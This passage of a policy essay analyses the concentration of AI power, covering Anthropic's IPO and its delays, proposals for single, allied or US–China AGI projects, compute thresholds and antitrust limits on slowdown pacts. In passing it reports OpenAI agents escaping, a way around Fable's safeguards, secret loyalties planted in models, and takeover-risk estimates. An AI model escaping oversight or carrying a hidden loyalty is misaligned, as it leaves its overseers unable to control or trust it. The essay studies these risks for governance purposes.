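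The Center organised *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which appeared on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. The signatories call Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and urge people to reject its "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of the greater good". They include the Nobel laureate Oliver Hart and the Turing Award winner Judea Pearl. The founder of PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt AI development, signed alongside Guillaume Verdon, who wants AI built as fast as possible.

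Public documents support the charge about investors. Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* reports that Anthropic's share prospectus describes a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of Claude helps to build the next. By September, Claude reportedly accounted for more than 90 percent of the company's code contributions. The record on lobbying is mixed. Lansing (2026) writes in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* that Anthropic publicly opposed SB 1047, a California safety bill, in 2024 and later endorsed SB 53, a much weaker bill.

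The range of signatories makes the statement hard to dismiss as one camp's complaint. But it is about Anthropic's conduct, and the signatories did not test whether its models are less safe than other companies' models. Some signatories also run AI companies.

*Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (The National, 2026) reports that Anthropic did not immediately respond to a request for comment. The next day, Amodei published a message marking the share listing. *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* (Hindustan Times) reports his promise that Anthropic would pace the training and release of its systems for as long as safety required, and would not "bend to either business or political pressure". The promise is broad, but Anthropic itself judges whether it has kept it.

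Amodei had already answered similar complaints from Nathan Calvin more specifically. Mowshowitz relays Amodei's list of costly choices, which includes delaying Mythos, refusing to sell to companies based in China, strictly filtering biological information and clashing with the Department of War. Amodei has since argued that federal AI rules should set a minimum that states can exceed, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. Anthropic had earlier shared a draft bill with Congress that would have overridden significant parts of state law.

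### Employees who wanted the government to act

In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support international work on the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They wrote that their companies were close to fully automating AI research, that this would bring serious risks, and that having the option to slow down was a good response.

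IFP finds some support for the first of these claims. The length of software tasks that AI can complete has been doubling about every seven months, and METR's simple forecast is that AI will automate more than 99 percent of AI research tasks by 2032. Evidence for the other two claims is thinner, and IFP criticises the letter for giving no specific justification and for leaving "pacing" vague. IFP proposes defining pacing more narrowly. Experts would set thresholds for the riskiest kinds of automated research, and a company that crossed one would have incentives to move staff and chips into safety work or into spreading existing AI.

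IFP also recommends lengthening the American lead, partly through tighter chip controls, to give the country more time to manage these risks. The extra time would help only if companies or the government used it for safety. A longer national lead also wouldn't widen the gaps of a few months between American companies.

Company leaders responded warmly to the letter. Sam Altman, Dario Amodei, his co-founder Jack Clark and the former Google DeepMind chief Demis Hassabis have publicly suggested that they would support managing the pace of AI. Their support commits them to little until somebody sets a binding limit. The letter is better evidence than their statements of the pressure inside these companies, because over a thousand people who know the work looked to government and international coordination for a way to slow it.

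### Delays that cost something

The Mythos delay is the best example of a leader giving up an advantage. A four-month delay corresponds to about 4.7 points on Epoch AI's index, almost as much as Fable 5.2's lead in November. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, calling it a Mythos-class model made safe for general use, Fable 5 was one point ahead of OpenAI's best model. That fits Amodei's account that a lead of several months had mostly disappeared.

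It is still moderate evidence at best. Anthropic itself reported both the size of the lead and the date the model was ready. A developer can also use a model for its own research while holding it back from customers, so Anthropic may have lost sales while continuing work on the next model. Mowshowitz accepts that Amodei's choices cost the company a great deal, but thinks other considerations forced the company to make several of them.

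Anthropic put off pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Lotz (2026) reported the decision on 30 November in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Amodei says the company did this to improve alignment and to protect the model from theft, and that no incident prompted it. Six weeks corresponds to 1.6 points, about a third of Anthropic's lead on 9 November.

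Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the new one. Anthropic's share prospectus had already disclosed a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there would carry legal risk, so some delay probably occurred. But the company kept selling new models throughout, and its shares rose about 7 percent on the day of the announcement. Some of that rise may have come from index funds, which had to buy the stock that day.

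Anthropic has also moved dozens of technical staff into safety and security work and plans to move more than 100 others, as Diario TI reports. It will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using that model to make future ones more capable. Amodei describes such steps as experiments, so the company can drop them. He wants the law to require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days, because self-regulation fails if even one company refuses to take part.

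| Delay | Length | Progress forgone at 14 points a year | Main reason to doubt it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release of Mythos | About 4 months | 4.7 points | Internal use could continue |
| Pretraining of Anthropic's next model | At least 6 weeks | 1.6 points | Outsiders cannot see either start date |
| Wait before using a new model for capability research | 14 days per model | 0.5 points | Anthropic decides what counts as safety work |

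OpenAI paused because its agents escaped in July, so the pause is little evidence of what the company would do with a comfortable lead. Experts who spoke to the Associated Press saw other motives behind the two companies' public warnings, which came shortly before elections and planned share sales.

In June 2026 the White House forced another interruption, using export controls to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after learning of a way around Fable's safeguards. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #173* that Amodei had told officials he saw no need for a shutdown. Anthropic later restored both models. The case shows that a government can take a leading model off the market within days, but it is not evidence of a company's restraint.

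### Incentives and intentions

Anthropic's decision to drop its pledge shows that a promise to pause alone is hard to keep in a close race. It is much weaker evidence about whether the company was sincere, because in the race models even developers that fear a catastrophe may speed up when their rivals do.

Such conduct reveals little about a company's sincerity, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose an observer thinks a company is as likely to be sincere as not. If 70 percent of sincere companies and 90 percent of insincere ones would drop the pledge, seeing the company drop it should lower the observer's confidence in its sincerity only from 50 to 44 percent. A costly delay is stronger evidence. If half of sincere companies but only a fifth of insincere ones would accept one, seeing the delay should raise confidence from 50 to 71 percent. But if two-fifths of insincere companies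 would also delay, perhaps because they fear lawsuits or government pressure, confidence should rise only to 56 percent.

A company's sincerity may matter less than it seems. Investors, competitors and a shrinking lead put pressure on an honest chief executive too, and a successor might have different aims. An insincere company could still behave carefully if inspectors and the law forced it to.

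No developer has yet had a lead of a year or more over its nearest rival that outsiders could confirm, so nobody knows how a company would use one. Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment with volunteers gave only weak evidence that careful leaders stay careful. Better evidence could come from the embedded evaluators Amodei has invited into Anthropic, who have access much like an employee's. If they recorded when each model was ready, when the company had planned to train the next one, and what it did with its chips in between, outsiders could measure the next delay without relying on the company's word.

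## Plans for one national project, a coalition of states or many developers

Governments could decide who may train frontier models and on what terms, instead of relying on a leading company's promises. Researchers have worked out plans for a single national project, for coalitions of states, and for a large field of developers that all move at the same speed. Nobody has built any of these institutions, so the evidence is scenario analysis, in which an author describes an arrangement, reasons about how governments and companies would react, and looks for similar historical cases. This can expose a plan's weak points, but it can't establish how likely the plan is to work. Most of the probabilities given for these plans are guesses by people who favour one of them.

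### One Western project or several

In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?*, Davidson and Hadshar compare having several American developers with having a centralised project, in which only one organisation trains frontier models. The US government could create such a project by merging the companies or by shutting down all but the leader. The project would then control all the compute the West uses for frontier training.

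A single project would largely end racing among Western companies, but Davidson and Hadshar expect this to help less than it might seem, because regulation could also slow separate companies down and teams within the project might still compete. Rivalry also has some good effects, since companies look for faults in one another's models and publish safety research to appear more responsible.

A single national project could help or hurt the US in its race with China. Pooling American compute might lengthen the US lead and leave more time for a pause at the most dangerous stage. But China might respond by centralising its own development, blockading Taiwan or trying harder to steal American models. A large government project might also be slow and bureaucratic. And a government that had created the project to beat China could find it politically hard to stop the project, even with a lead long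 enough to make stopping safe.

Davidson and Hadshar are more confident that a single project would concentrate power. It would have no Western competitors with the expertise and motive to expose misconduct. It would have little need to sell its best models, so everyone else would have weaker AI. It would also probably work more closely with the government than any of several companies would. The government could add safeguards, such as letting many companies sell access to the project's models or banning the project from political lobbying. But its leaders might later drop such rules, whereas a company with competitors must sell good models to survive.

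One reader of the essay used invented numbers to argue that a single project might be easier to protect from thieves. If spies have a 50 percent chance of stealing a model from one project, having to divide their effort among three might lower their chance against each to 33 percent. Their chance of succeeding at least once would then be 1 − 0.67³, or about 70 percent. Three projects would be as secure as one only if each cut its own risk to about 21 percent. This assumes that the three attempts are independent and that one theft does as much damage as three. The essay's defenders reply that several projects need only be secure enough, and that the US government could probably protect two to five of them against foreign states.

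Davidson and Hadshar tentatively prefer several projects. They have not seen a design that would stop a single project from ignoring its checks once it became powerful. They also put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10 percent, and their conclusion depends heavily on that estimate. If the risk is 10 percent, a single project that eliminated it would still do more harm than good if it raised the risk of an equally bad dictatorship by more than 10 percentage points. A project that only halved a 50 percent risk could justify raising the risk of dictatorship by up to 25 points.

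Some readers objected that the essay gives too little weight to the risk of an AI takeover. One compared each AGI project to drawing a ball from an urn that contains some disastrous balls. If a single bad draw can ruin everyone, the world should draw as rarely as possible, which is the weakest-link case from the race models. Davidson answered that one good project might save the others, for instance by sharing a way to align AI or by proving that ordinary training methods produce dangerous systems. He thought the odds would be better with five projects, two of which had solved alignment, than with one project that had a two-in-five chance of solving it. But he thought this could reverse once AI could design world-ending weapons. A later reply suggested that two projects are probably better than either one or six.

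The critic also argued that regulation strict enough to stop racing would amount to centralisation, because one authority would decide who could train which models. Davidson and Hadshar distinguish the two because a regulator that approves training runs does not own the resulting models. Other readers expected a government project to slow progress. The essay treats this as a drawback because it could shorten the lead over China, but slower progress is an advantage for anyone who wants more time for safety research.

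If several projects remain, a regulator could still limit how far one gets ahead. Davidson and Hadshar suggest requiring the leader to sell its rivals the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of models that used a tenth of the effective compute of its best one. Effective compute treats better algorithms as if they were extra chips. If effective compute at the frontier grows by a factor of g each year, a buyer can be behind by at most

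lead in years = ln 10 / ln g

At tenfold growth, the limit is 12 months. If AI took over AI research and growth rose to a thousandfold, the limit would fall to four months. This limit tightens automatically when progress speeds up, unlike one fixed in months.

### One project for training, many companies for products

A compromise from the discussion of Davidson and Hadshar's essay would have a single "Pre-Training Project" do the large basic training runs, test the models for catastrophic risks, and do only the further training needed for those tests and its own research. The law would ban the project from any other activity, so it could not charge customers monopoly prices or spend money on lobbying. More than five private companies would adapt the project's models, build products and sell access.

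This design concentrates all capability in one project but spreads sales among competing sellers. It would end the Western race to train larger models, and customers would still benefit from competition. Inspectors would enforce the limits on the project, but the design's supporters say more work is needed to find out whether anyone could enforce them reliably.

The hardest limit to enforce may be on the project's own use of its models. The proposal lets the project make AI agents for AI research, so its staff would have the strongest research systems before anyone else. A secret loyalty planted during initial training could also pass into every company's products. Competition among the companies that adapt the models would not reveal a fault they all share, so the proposal assumes that outsiders can inspect the training itself.

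### A commanding lead for democracies

Some plans would give the lead to a group of countries. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei proposed an "entente" of democracies that would secure the chip supply chain, build powerful AI quickly and keep advanced chips from its adversaries. The coalition would use its lead to gain military superiority, and would offer a share of AI's benefits to countries that supported its strategy. He did not say how long a lead or how large a share of compute the coalition would need.

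The physicist Max Tegmark replied the same month in *The Hopium Wars* that the coalition would be racing to build something it did not know how to control. He argued that if superintelligence escaped its makers' control, neither the democracies nor China would win. He wanted the United States and China each to impose safety standards on its own companies, out of self-interest, and to develop AI tools that people can control.

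The case for the entente depends largely on whether its lead could give it enough time to solve the control problem. Amodei has since estimated that the leading American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of China, while Lifland thinks making AI safe would take many years. Trying to lengthen the lead could also backfire, because a hostile and fairly capable rival might cut corners on safety as it fell behind, as in the model by Stafford and colleagues.

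The entente also has few outside checks, since it aims to be stronger than any opponent. Protection against abuse would have to come from elections and courts in the member countries, and from members restraining one another. If one member supplied most of the chips and the best models, the others might not be able to restrain it.

### An AGI project modelled on Intelsat

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) sets out detailed rules for restraining the strongest member. It borrows them from Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global communications satellite system.

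The United States had the money and technology to build that system alone. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains that the US chose to share ownership largely to compete with the Soviet Union for influence in developing countries. Under the first agreements, in 1964, the US had 60.1 percent of the votes and a guarantee that its share would never fall below 50.5 percent. Fourteen kinds of important decision also needed support from other members holding 12.5 percent of the votes.

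For some of these decisions, the requirement fell to 8.5 percent after 60 days without agreement. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly that share, so the Europeans could delay such a decision but not block it permanently. In practice, the members made most decisions unanimously. The US also kept its promise to renegotiate, and the final agreements, which took effect in 1973, capped its vote at 40 percent.

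The AGI version would have nine founding members: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The last four matter to the chip supply chain. Forethought leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make it easier for China to join later.

Members could train a model with more than 10²⁷ FLOP outside the project only if the project approved and could verify that the model would not automate AI research. A FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, and the limit is 50 times the compute OpenAI used to train GPT-4. The project would hire one or more existing companies and pay for training runs perhaps 3 to 10 times larger than they would otherwise be. If the compute needed for a given level of performance keeps falling by a factor of three each year, the rate Davidson and colleagues reported, a rival that knew the same methods but trained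 at the usual size would be about one to two years behind. Non-member countries that obeyed the training limit would get access to some models and a share of the profits, while countries that broke it would lose all AI-related trade.

The United States would own 52 percent of the project, and the other eight founders would together own 15 percent. Another 10 percent would be reserved for countries in good standing, and the remaining 23 percent would be for sale to other countries and to companies. Votes would be proportional to ownership, except that companies would get none. The US could therefore decide ordinary matters alone. Major decisions, such as which values to give the AI and when to deploy it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members.

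Requiring the founding members' agreement could matter more than the share of votes. If companies bought the whole 23 percent and the project counted only shares with voting rights, the US would hold 52 of the remaining 77 percentage points, or 67.5 percent of the votes, which is enough for a two-thirds majority without any ally. The draft treaty in Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* requires only two-thirds of the votes, not the founders' separate agreement. If it required both, the US would need the support of five of its eight partners, and any four could block a major decision.

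Physical controls would back up the votes. Half of the project's compute would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches for the data centres. The project would also encrypt the model's weights so that no country could use them alone. One method that Forethought mentions, Shamir's secret sharing, hides the key in a curve. If six of the nine founders must agree, the curve is

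f(x) = key + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³ + a₄x⁴ + a₅x⁵

Each founder receives one point on the curve. Any six points determine the curve and therefore the key, which is the curve's value at x = 0. With the right kind of arithmetic, five points reveal nothing about the key.

This protects a stored model better than one in use. Once six founders have unlocked the model to run it in an American data centre, the US could seize the building and keep the model running unless its partners' kill switches worked. Forethought concedes that the US might refuse to accept those switches. It offers a weaker alternative that lets each founder destroy only the chips it owns.

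The plan assumes that the United States would keep its promises after AGI arrives, as it did with satellites. But Intelsat needed other countries to build ground stations or allow them on their territory, so the US had a continuing reason to cooperate. The draft treaty puts off the final arrangements until as late as five years after AGI. By then, a country with physical control of the project might need its partners much less.

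The note's author has also become more hesitant about the plan since writing the note. The author now gives more weight to the possibilities that AI will speed up its own development only modestly and that ordinary commercial incentives will solve alignment. Both would weaken the case for a monopoly.

### Allies and companies together

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Haydn Belfield proposes that allied governments and companies pool their compute in a US-led public-private partnership. One model for this is the F-35 fighter jet programme, in which countries that contributed more money received more technology and earlier deliveries. Belfield acknowledges that the programme is notorious for delays and cost overruns.

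The partnership would start with a pilot project and expand gradually, absorbing the remaining frontier projects only near the end. Belfield compares it with a private project and a purely national one, ranking them from 1 (best) to 3 (worst):

| Property | Private | National | US-led allied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Secure against theft | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Safe | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Unlikely to provoke a race | 2 | 3 | 1 |
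| Peaceful | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Hard to misuse | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Feasible | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The allied project ranks first on five of the seven properties, but the ranks do not show how large the differences are. If an allied project were almost impossible to set up, being slightly more legitimate than a national project would not make up for it. The ranking also relies on judgement. Belfield expects several governments to be more careful than one, while Forethought worries that shared control could produce slow and incompetent decisions.

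Belfield proposes checks on the partners that could be built into the chips. With multiparty control, the chips would begin a large training run only after all the partners had approved it cryptographically. This would give every partner a veto, which is a stronger check than the Intelsat plan's two-thirds rule but makes deadlock more likely. A separate agreement would stop exports of advanced chips to countries without certified AI regulation.

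The plan assumes that frontier models will keep needing enormous amounts of compute. Belfield accepts that the case would be much weaker if better algorithms, or training spread across many sites, made large clusters unnecessary. The partnership would also be more dangerous to others if it failed to restrain itself, because it would include the most important chip suppliers and few countries could cut off its chip supply.

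A coalition could also form without the United States. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) argues for a partnership of mid-sized "bridge powers" that would train its own frontier models. It estimates that the United States controls about 75 percent of the world's AI compute, China 15 percent and the European Union 5 percent. That leaves at most 10 percent for all countries other than the United States and China, about the share that OpenAI used at the end of 2025. Such a coalition might keep one developer near the frontier if it pooled almost all of that compute, but it would be far from dominating anyone. Its main value would be as an alternative supplier and a check on the leaders.

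### Plan A: a slowdown with many developers

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, recommends a deal between the United States and China rather than a commanding lead. In its recommended scenario, called Plan A, the deal delays superintelligence from about 2030 until 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the plan would also spread power across more companies and countries.

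Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who co-wrote the plan, explained its four principles in an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026). Governments would slow AI research to buy time, and developers would publish almost everything about how they train their models. As a result, many companies and countries would catch up with the frontier. Finally, governments would make the build-up of compute reversible, so that if the agreement broke down, the race would not be faster than before.

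In the scenario, the deal begins in 2029 with a pause in training while each country declares its chips and lets the other inspect them. According to Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), companies resume training in the early 2030s, but only in data centres that both governments monitor and only below a shared ceiling on capability, which the governments raise together. In the mid-2030s, the governments pause at AI as capable as the best human experts and use those systems under heavy guard to work on alignment.

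Plan A in effect extends Gan's common rule to China and adds open publication, which removed the contest between developers in Gan's model. No company would have much of a lead for long. The scenario gives the United States 35 percent of compute, China 20 percent and the rest of the world 45 percent (Hamamoto 2026, *What Is AI 2040?*). This would halve the American share estimated by Epoch AI and double the Chinese one. By the earlier test of whether others could resist, a 35 percent share is safe only if a little over half of everyone else's strength would be used against its holder.

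Each country would regulate its own companies, and the others would check that it did. To deter cheating, the United States would build new data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China would build its own in Canada. If the deal collapsed, each would destroy its exposed compute to keep the other from seizing it. In the scenario, the world's compute grows about 200-fold between 2029 and 2034, and without the destruction, a renewed race would begin with all those extra chips.

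### Whether the deal would hold

Within a year of the agreement, each side in the scenario is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1 percent of the world's compute. The figures Hamamoto reports imply a world total of about 280 million H100-equivalents by then, so 1 percent would be 2.8 million, more than OpenAI used in total at the end of 2025. Alexander puts the hidden share at 1.5 percent and cites the AI Futures Project's calculation that a secret programme with that much compute would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

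Open research could shorten that time, because a secret programme could use every published method. One critic, responding to the AI Futures Project's announcement, argued that researchers would probably find an algorithm so efficient that superintelligence could run on modest hardware. The critic wanted to restrict publication, as governments already do for nuclear weapons research. The authors replied that Plan A does try to slow algorithmic progress, and that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge whether an AI system was safe. Outsiders would also find it harder to detect secret loyalties.

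Another participant proposed a variant called Plan A*, which would let algorithms improve but severely restrict the supply of new chips. The participant thought this might gain 15 to 30 years. With fewer chips, there would be less to destroy if the deal failed, but also fewer AI systems working on alignment.

The agreement must also last more than a decade. Alexander points out that the main nuclear arms treaties between the United States and Russia lasted for decades but have expired, and that the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely survived two years. The plan therefore aims to reach trustworthy AI before the agreement is likely to fall apart. China might agree because it is behind, so an enforced tie would improve its position. By the same reasoning, the United States would give up more, and might change its mind if it began to think it could win.

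Another objection is that Plan A has no procedure for settling disagreements. Its inspectors can count chips, but each time the two governments raise the ceiling, they must also agree that the next models will be safe. Suppose American regulators accept a company's safety evidence and Chinese regulators reject it. The Intelsat plan would settle the dispute by a vote, but under Plan A the two sides would have to keep talking, accept a delay or let the agreement fail.

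Kokotajlo expects hundreds of officials on each side to stay in constant contact, much as American and Soviet staff did during the Second World War. That might work, but those allies were fighting a common enemy. The scenario also assumes that America makes only good decisions, so it can't show what would happen to the arrangement after a bad one.

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* criticizes the AI 2040 plan but favors two of its proposals. One would narrow the gap between companies' internal models and those the public can use, and the other would let outsiders understand how companies train their AI. Governments could adopt either without a deal with China.

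In the Plan A scenario, power would be widely spread until about 2040, when governments would give aligned AI systems the final say over matters such as nuclear weapons. People would still make ordinary policy, but the AI systems could refuse orders to launch missiles or carry out a coup. Eventually people could no longer shut everything down. Plan A therefore prevents one company or country from gaining permanent control only by giving AI systems a form of control that people could not take back.

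### How Plan A compares with its alternatives

The scenario's authors also describe other ways the United States could respond. Under Plan B, it merges its leading AI projects into one under the president's control, sabotages China's programme and uses the longer lead to work on safety. Under Plan C, the leading American developer uses up some of its lead on safety, and a variant, C+, adds domestic regulation. Under Plan D, companies race at nearly full speed. Hamamoto takes the estimates below from a supplement to the scenario. They are Lifland's, except for the last column, which gives the range among five of the authors.

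| Plan | Who has the lead | Time from automated coding to AI able to take over | Chance of avoiding an AI takeover | Chance of a great future | Chance that it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Nobody for long | About 6 years | 72% | 42% | 3–15% |
| B | One US project | 2–3 years | 50% | 25% | 8–15% |
| C+ | Regulated US companies | About 1.5 years | 45% | 25% | 8–25% |
| C | One US company | About 1.1 years | 40% | 20% | 10–20% |
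| D | Whoever is fastest | About 1 year | 25% | 10% | 25–50% |

A great future is about four times as likely under Plan A as under Plan D, mostly because avoiding a takeover is 2.9 times as likely. If there is no takeover, the chance of a great future is still higher under Plan A, at about 58 percent compared with 40 percent under Plan D, so spreading power more widely may also help.

These figures are rough estimates from the people who designed Plan A, and Lifland is not confident in the exact numbers. They also disagree widely about the danger. Kokotajlo gives a 10 percent chance of avoiding a takeover under Plan D, while his co-author Ryan Greenblatt gives 55 percent. The odds of getting Plan A also vary by source, with Rodriguez and Cox reporting 5 to 20 percent. Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe at about 15 percent even if governments adopt Plan A.

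Plan B would concentrate the most power under the fewest checks. A president would control all the leading American developers, and foreign inspectors would have no access. The plan depends on sabotage slowing China without starting a war, and on the president spending the extra time on safety. The scenario warns that a government could easily carry out the sabotage without then slowing down for safety.

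Plan C needs less cooperation, but it depends on the leader being willing to use up its lead and on a few months being enough. In the scenario, the leading company pauses, its rivals catch up and the race resumes. Plan D leaves each company to restrain itself, and all five authors who gave estimates consider it the most likely path.

Since publishing the scenario, the team has suggested that the United States could begin with its own companies and invite China to match its rules later. Chinese developers learn much from American models, so slowing American companies would also slow them. One option would reserve 70 percent of each company's compute for customers and 25 percent for openly shared safety work, leaving 5 percent for everything else. In September 2026 Kokotajlo told a US Senate subcommittee that companies should cut AI research from about half of their compute to about 10 percent.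 Gan's common rule with at most 12 months of delay gives 7.7 percent of compute to capability research, which is between the 5 and 10 percent in these two proposals.

### Stopping everyone at a low limit

Under the strictest plans, nobody would have enough compute to advance the frontier. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned of extinction from AI, drafted such a treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). The United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, about a twentieth of the compute used for GPT-4. Any cluster with more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips would have to be in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s running at peak speed would take about two years to reach the training limit, so a violator would have to hide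 either a much larger cluster or a very long run.

This limit is a thousand times lower than the one in Forethought's draft treaty, and it makes no exception for a favoured project. Countries could keep using existing models, but no company or coalition could legally gain a capability lead. Inspectors and rival governments would enforce the limit, and other members would have to act against a country that broke it.

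Better algorithms would gradually weaken a fixed limit on compute. With the same threefold yearly fall in the compute needed, the capability that needs 10²⁷ FLOP today would need only 10²⁴ after

ln 1,000 / ln 3 ≈ 6.3 years

The treaty therefore also bans research that would bring superintelligence closer. If the ban made algorithmic progress ten times slower, the limit would hold for about 63 years instead of six. Enforcing the ban would be harder than counting chips, because researchers can work on ideas without a large data centre.

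The AI Futures Project's Plan S is a similar halt, and the group thinks it might be better than Plan A. It still recommends Plan A because it expects a halt to collapse within about a decade. With the most capable models frozen, researchers would have learned less about aligning stronger ones by the time the race restarted. But a halt is simpler, so regulators who don't understand AI well would have fewer chances to approve something dangerous. Someone who thinks alignment will take many decades, or that a ban could last that long, has good reason to prefer Plan S.

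## Limits already written into law and company rules

Nobody has put any of these plans into practice, but some numerical limits are already in use. American officials judge mergers partly by market share, and European and Californian lawmakers have set thresholds for the computation used to train a model. These officials and lawmakers were not trying to work out how much power one AI developer can safely hold.

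### Merger rules

Antitrust law protects competition between companies. In the United States, the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) review mergers, and the Department of Justice's *Guideline 1* explains when they presume that one is illegal. The merger must raise the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index by more than 100 points. It must also either leave the market's index above 1,800 or create a firm with more than 30 percent of the market. If the merging firms have shares of a and b percent, the index rises by

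(a + b)² − a² − b² = 2ab

The companies can try to rebut the presumption, but they need stronger evidence the further the merger goes past the thresholds.

Both numbers are partly conventions. In a 1963 bank merger case, the Supreme Court was sure that a 30 percent share was dangerous but declined to name the smallest share that would be. The agencies adopted the 1,800 level in 1982, raised it to 2,500 in 2010 and returned to 1,800 in 2023. The Congressional Research Service (2024) thought it unclear whether courts would give market structure as much weight as the agencies do. Mondaq's *Antitrust Agency Insights* still cites the 2023 guidelines in its third-quarter 2026 review.

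Shares of compute can stand in for market shares to show how the test works. If the market were only the five leading American developers, the index would start at about 2,220. Even a merger of the two smallest, Meta's lab and SpaceXAI, would add about 330 points, so the agencies would presume that any merger among the five was illegal. But if the market were all the world's operating compute, a merger of OpenAI and Anthropic would add only about 160 points and create a company with 18 percent of that compute. The index would probably stay far below 1,800, so the presumption wouldn't apply.

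The agencies ask whether a merger would harm competition, not whether it would make a catastrophe or a coup more likely. They count it as a harm when a merger ends rivalry between the companies, which is the main benefit of a merger in the race models. A merger that made AI safer could therefore fail the test. The 30 percent level is only coincidentally close to the 33 percent limit in the earlier illustration of resistance to a leader.

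The thresholds also don't forbid growth. If OpenAI bought enough chips to go from 28 to 60 percent of the five developers' compute, while the other four kept their relative sizes, the index would reach about 4,000. That is higher than the 3,300 that would follow a merger of OpenAI and Anthropic, but the agencies would have no merger to review. Other antitrust rules punish a company that gains or keeps a monopoly by shutting out rivals, but allow one to become dominant by offering a better product.

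Some deals combine companies' strengths without triggering a merger review. Mondaq's *Antitrust & Competition Technology 1H 2026 Update* describes deals in which a large company hires a start-up's founders and engineers and licenses its technology, as Nvidia did with the AI start-up Groq for $20 billion. Companies often don't have to notify antitrust agencies of such deals, because a non-exclusive licence and job contracts don't count as buying shares or assets. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said in January 2026 that the agency was examining whether companies had designed some of these deals to avoid notification.

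### Thresholds for training one model

Lawmakers who regulate AI directly have mostly based their rules on the number of operations, or FLOP, used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then test the model for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025.

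The American threshold is ten times higher. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, which used the same number, in 2024. The state's later law, SB 53, also uses it and took effect in January 2026, so state law now sets the American threshold.

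In *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues recommend using a compute threshold to pick out models for closer scrutiny. It suits that purpose because developers can estimate training compute before training starts, and because small companies and university researchers can't afford enough compute to reach the threshold. A developer that crosses it takes on extra duties but may continue training.

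These thresholds don't depend on how much compute a developer has. At peak speed, the roughly 0.87 million H100-equivalents that OpenAI had for research and training at the end of 2025 could perform 10²⁶ operations in about 32 hours. A company with a hundredth of that compute would need more than four months. Both could train a model above the threshold, but OpenAI could do so hundreds of times a year and the smaller company only two or three times.

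Frazier (2026), in *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults*, notes that provisions of two state laws, SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, apply only to developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue. This revenue test also triggers duties without setting any cap, and it spares small companies rather than restraining large ones.

As algorithms improve, developers need less compute to reach the same abilities, so regulators would have to keep lowering these thresholds to cover equally capable models. The limit in the proposed superintelligence treaty would have the same problem.

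Laws also differ in what they count. The EU counts the compute for all the work that improves a model before release, including fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data, while most estimates cover only the final pretraining run. Neither method includes the compute used to run the finished model for its users, which determines how many copies can work at once. That number matters a great deal if the danger is that AI workers could replace the people a usurper would otherwise need.

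### When rivals agree to slow down

A shared rule on the speed of AI development could greatly reduce the risk in Gan's model, but companies that arrange one among themselves may break antitrust law. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict trade unreasonably. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that courts could treat an agreement to slow AI development as one to restrict output or innovation. A law on joint research offers only partial protection.

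Amodei asked for an antitrust waiver in September 2026 so that frontier developers could discuss joint limits on their pace. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed versions of his proposal within hours (Miller, 2026, *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*). Four consumers soon sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, accusing them of an illegal agreement to slow AI. The plaintiffs built their complaint from the companies' public statements, including Altman's remark that OpenAI would not wait for a waiver (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). The alleged victims are paying subscribers, who would get weaker models for their money (Scripps News, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

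Companies may legally slow down at the same time if each decides to do so independently. In the race models, however, a company has little reason to slow down unless it knows that its rivals will. Rivals could give each other that assurance, but it could then be used as evidence of an illegal agreement.

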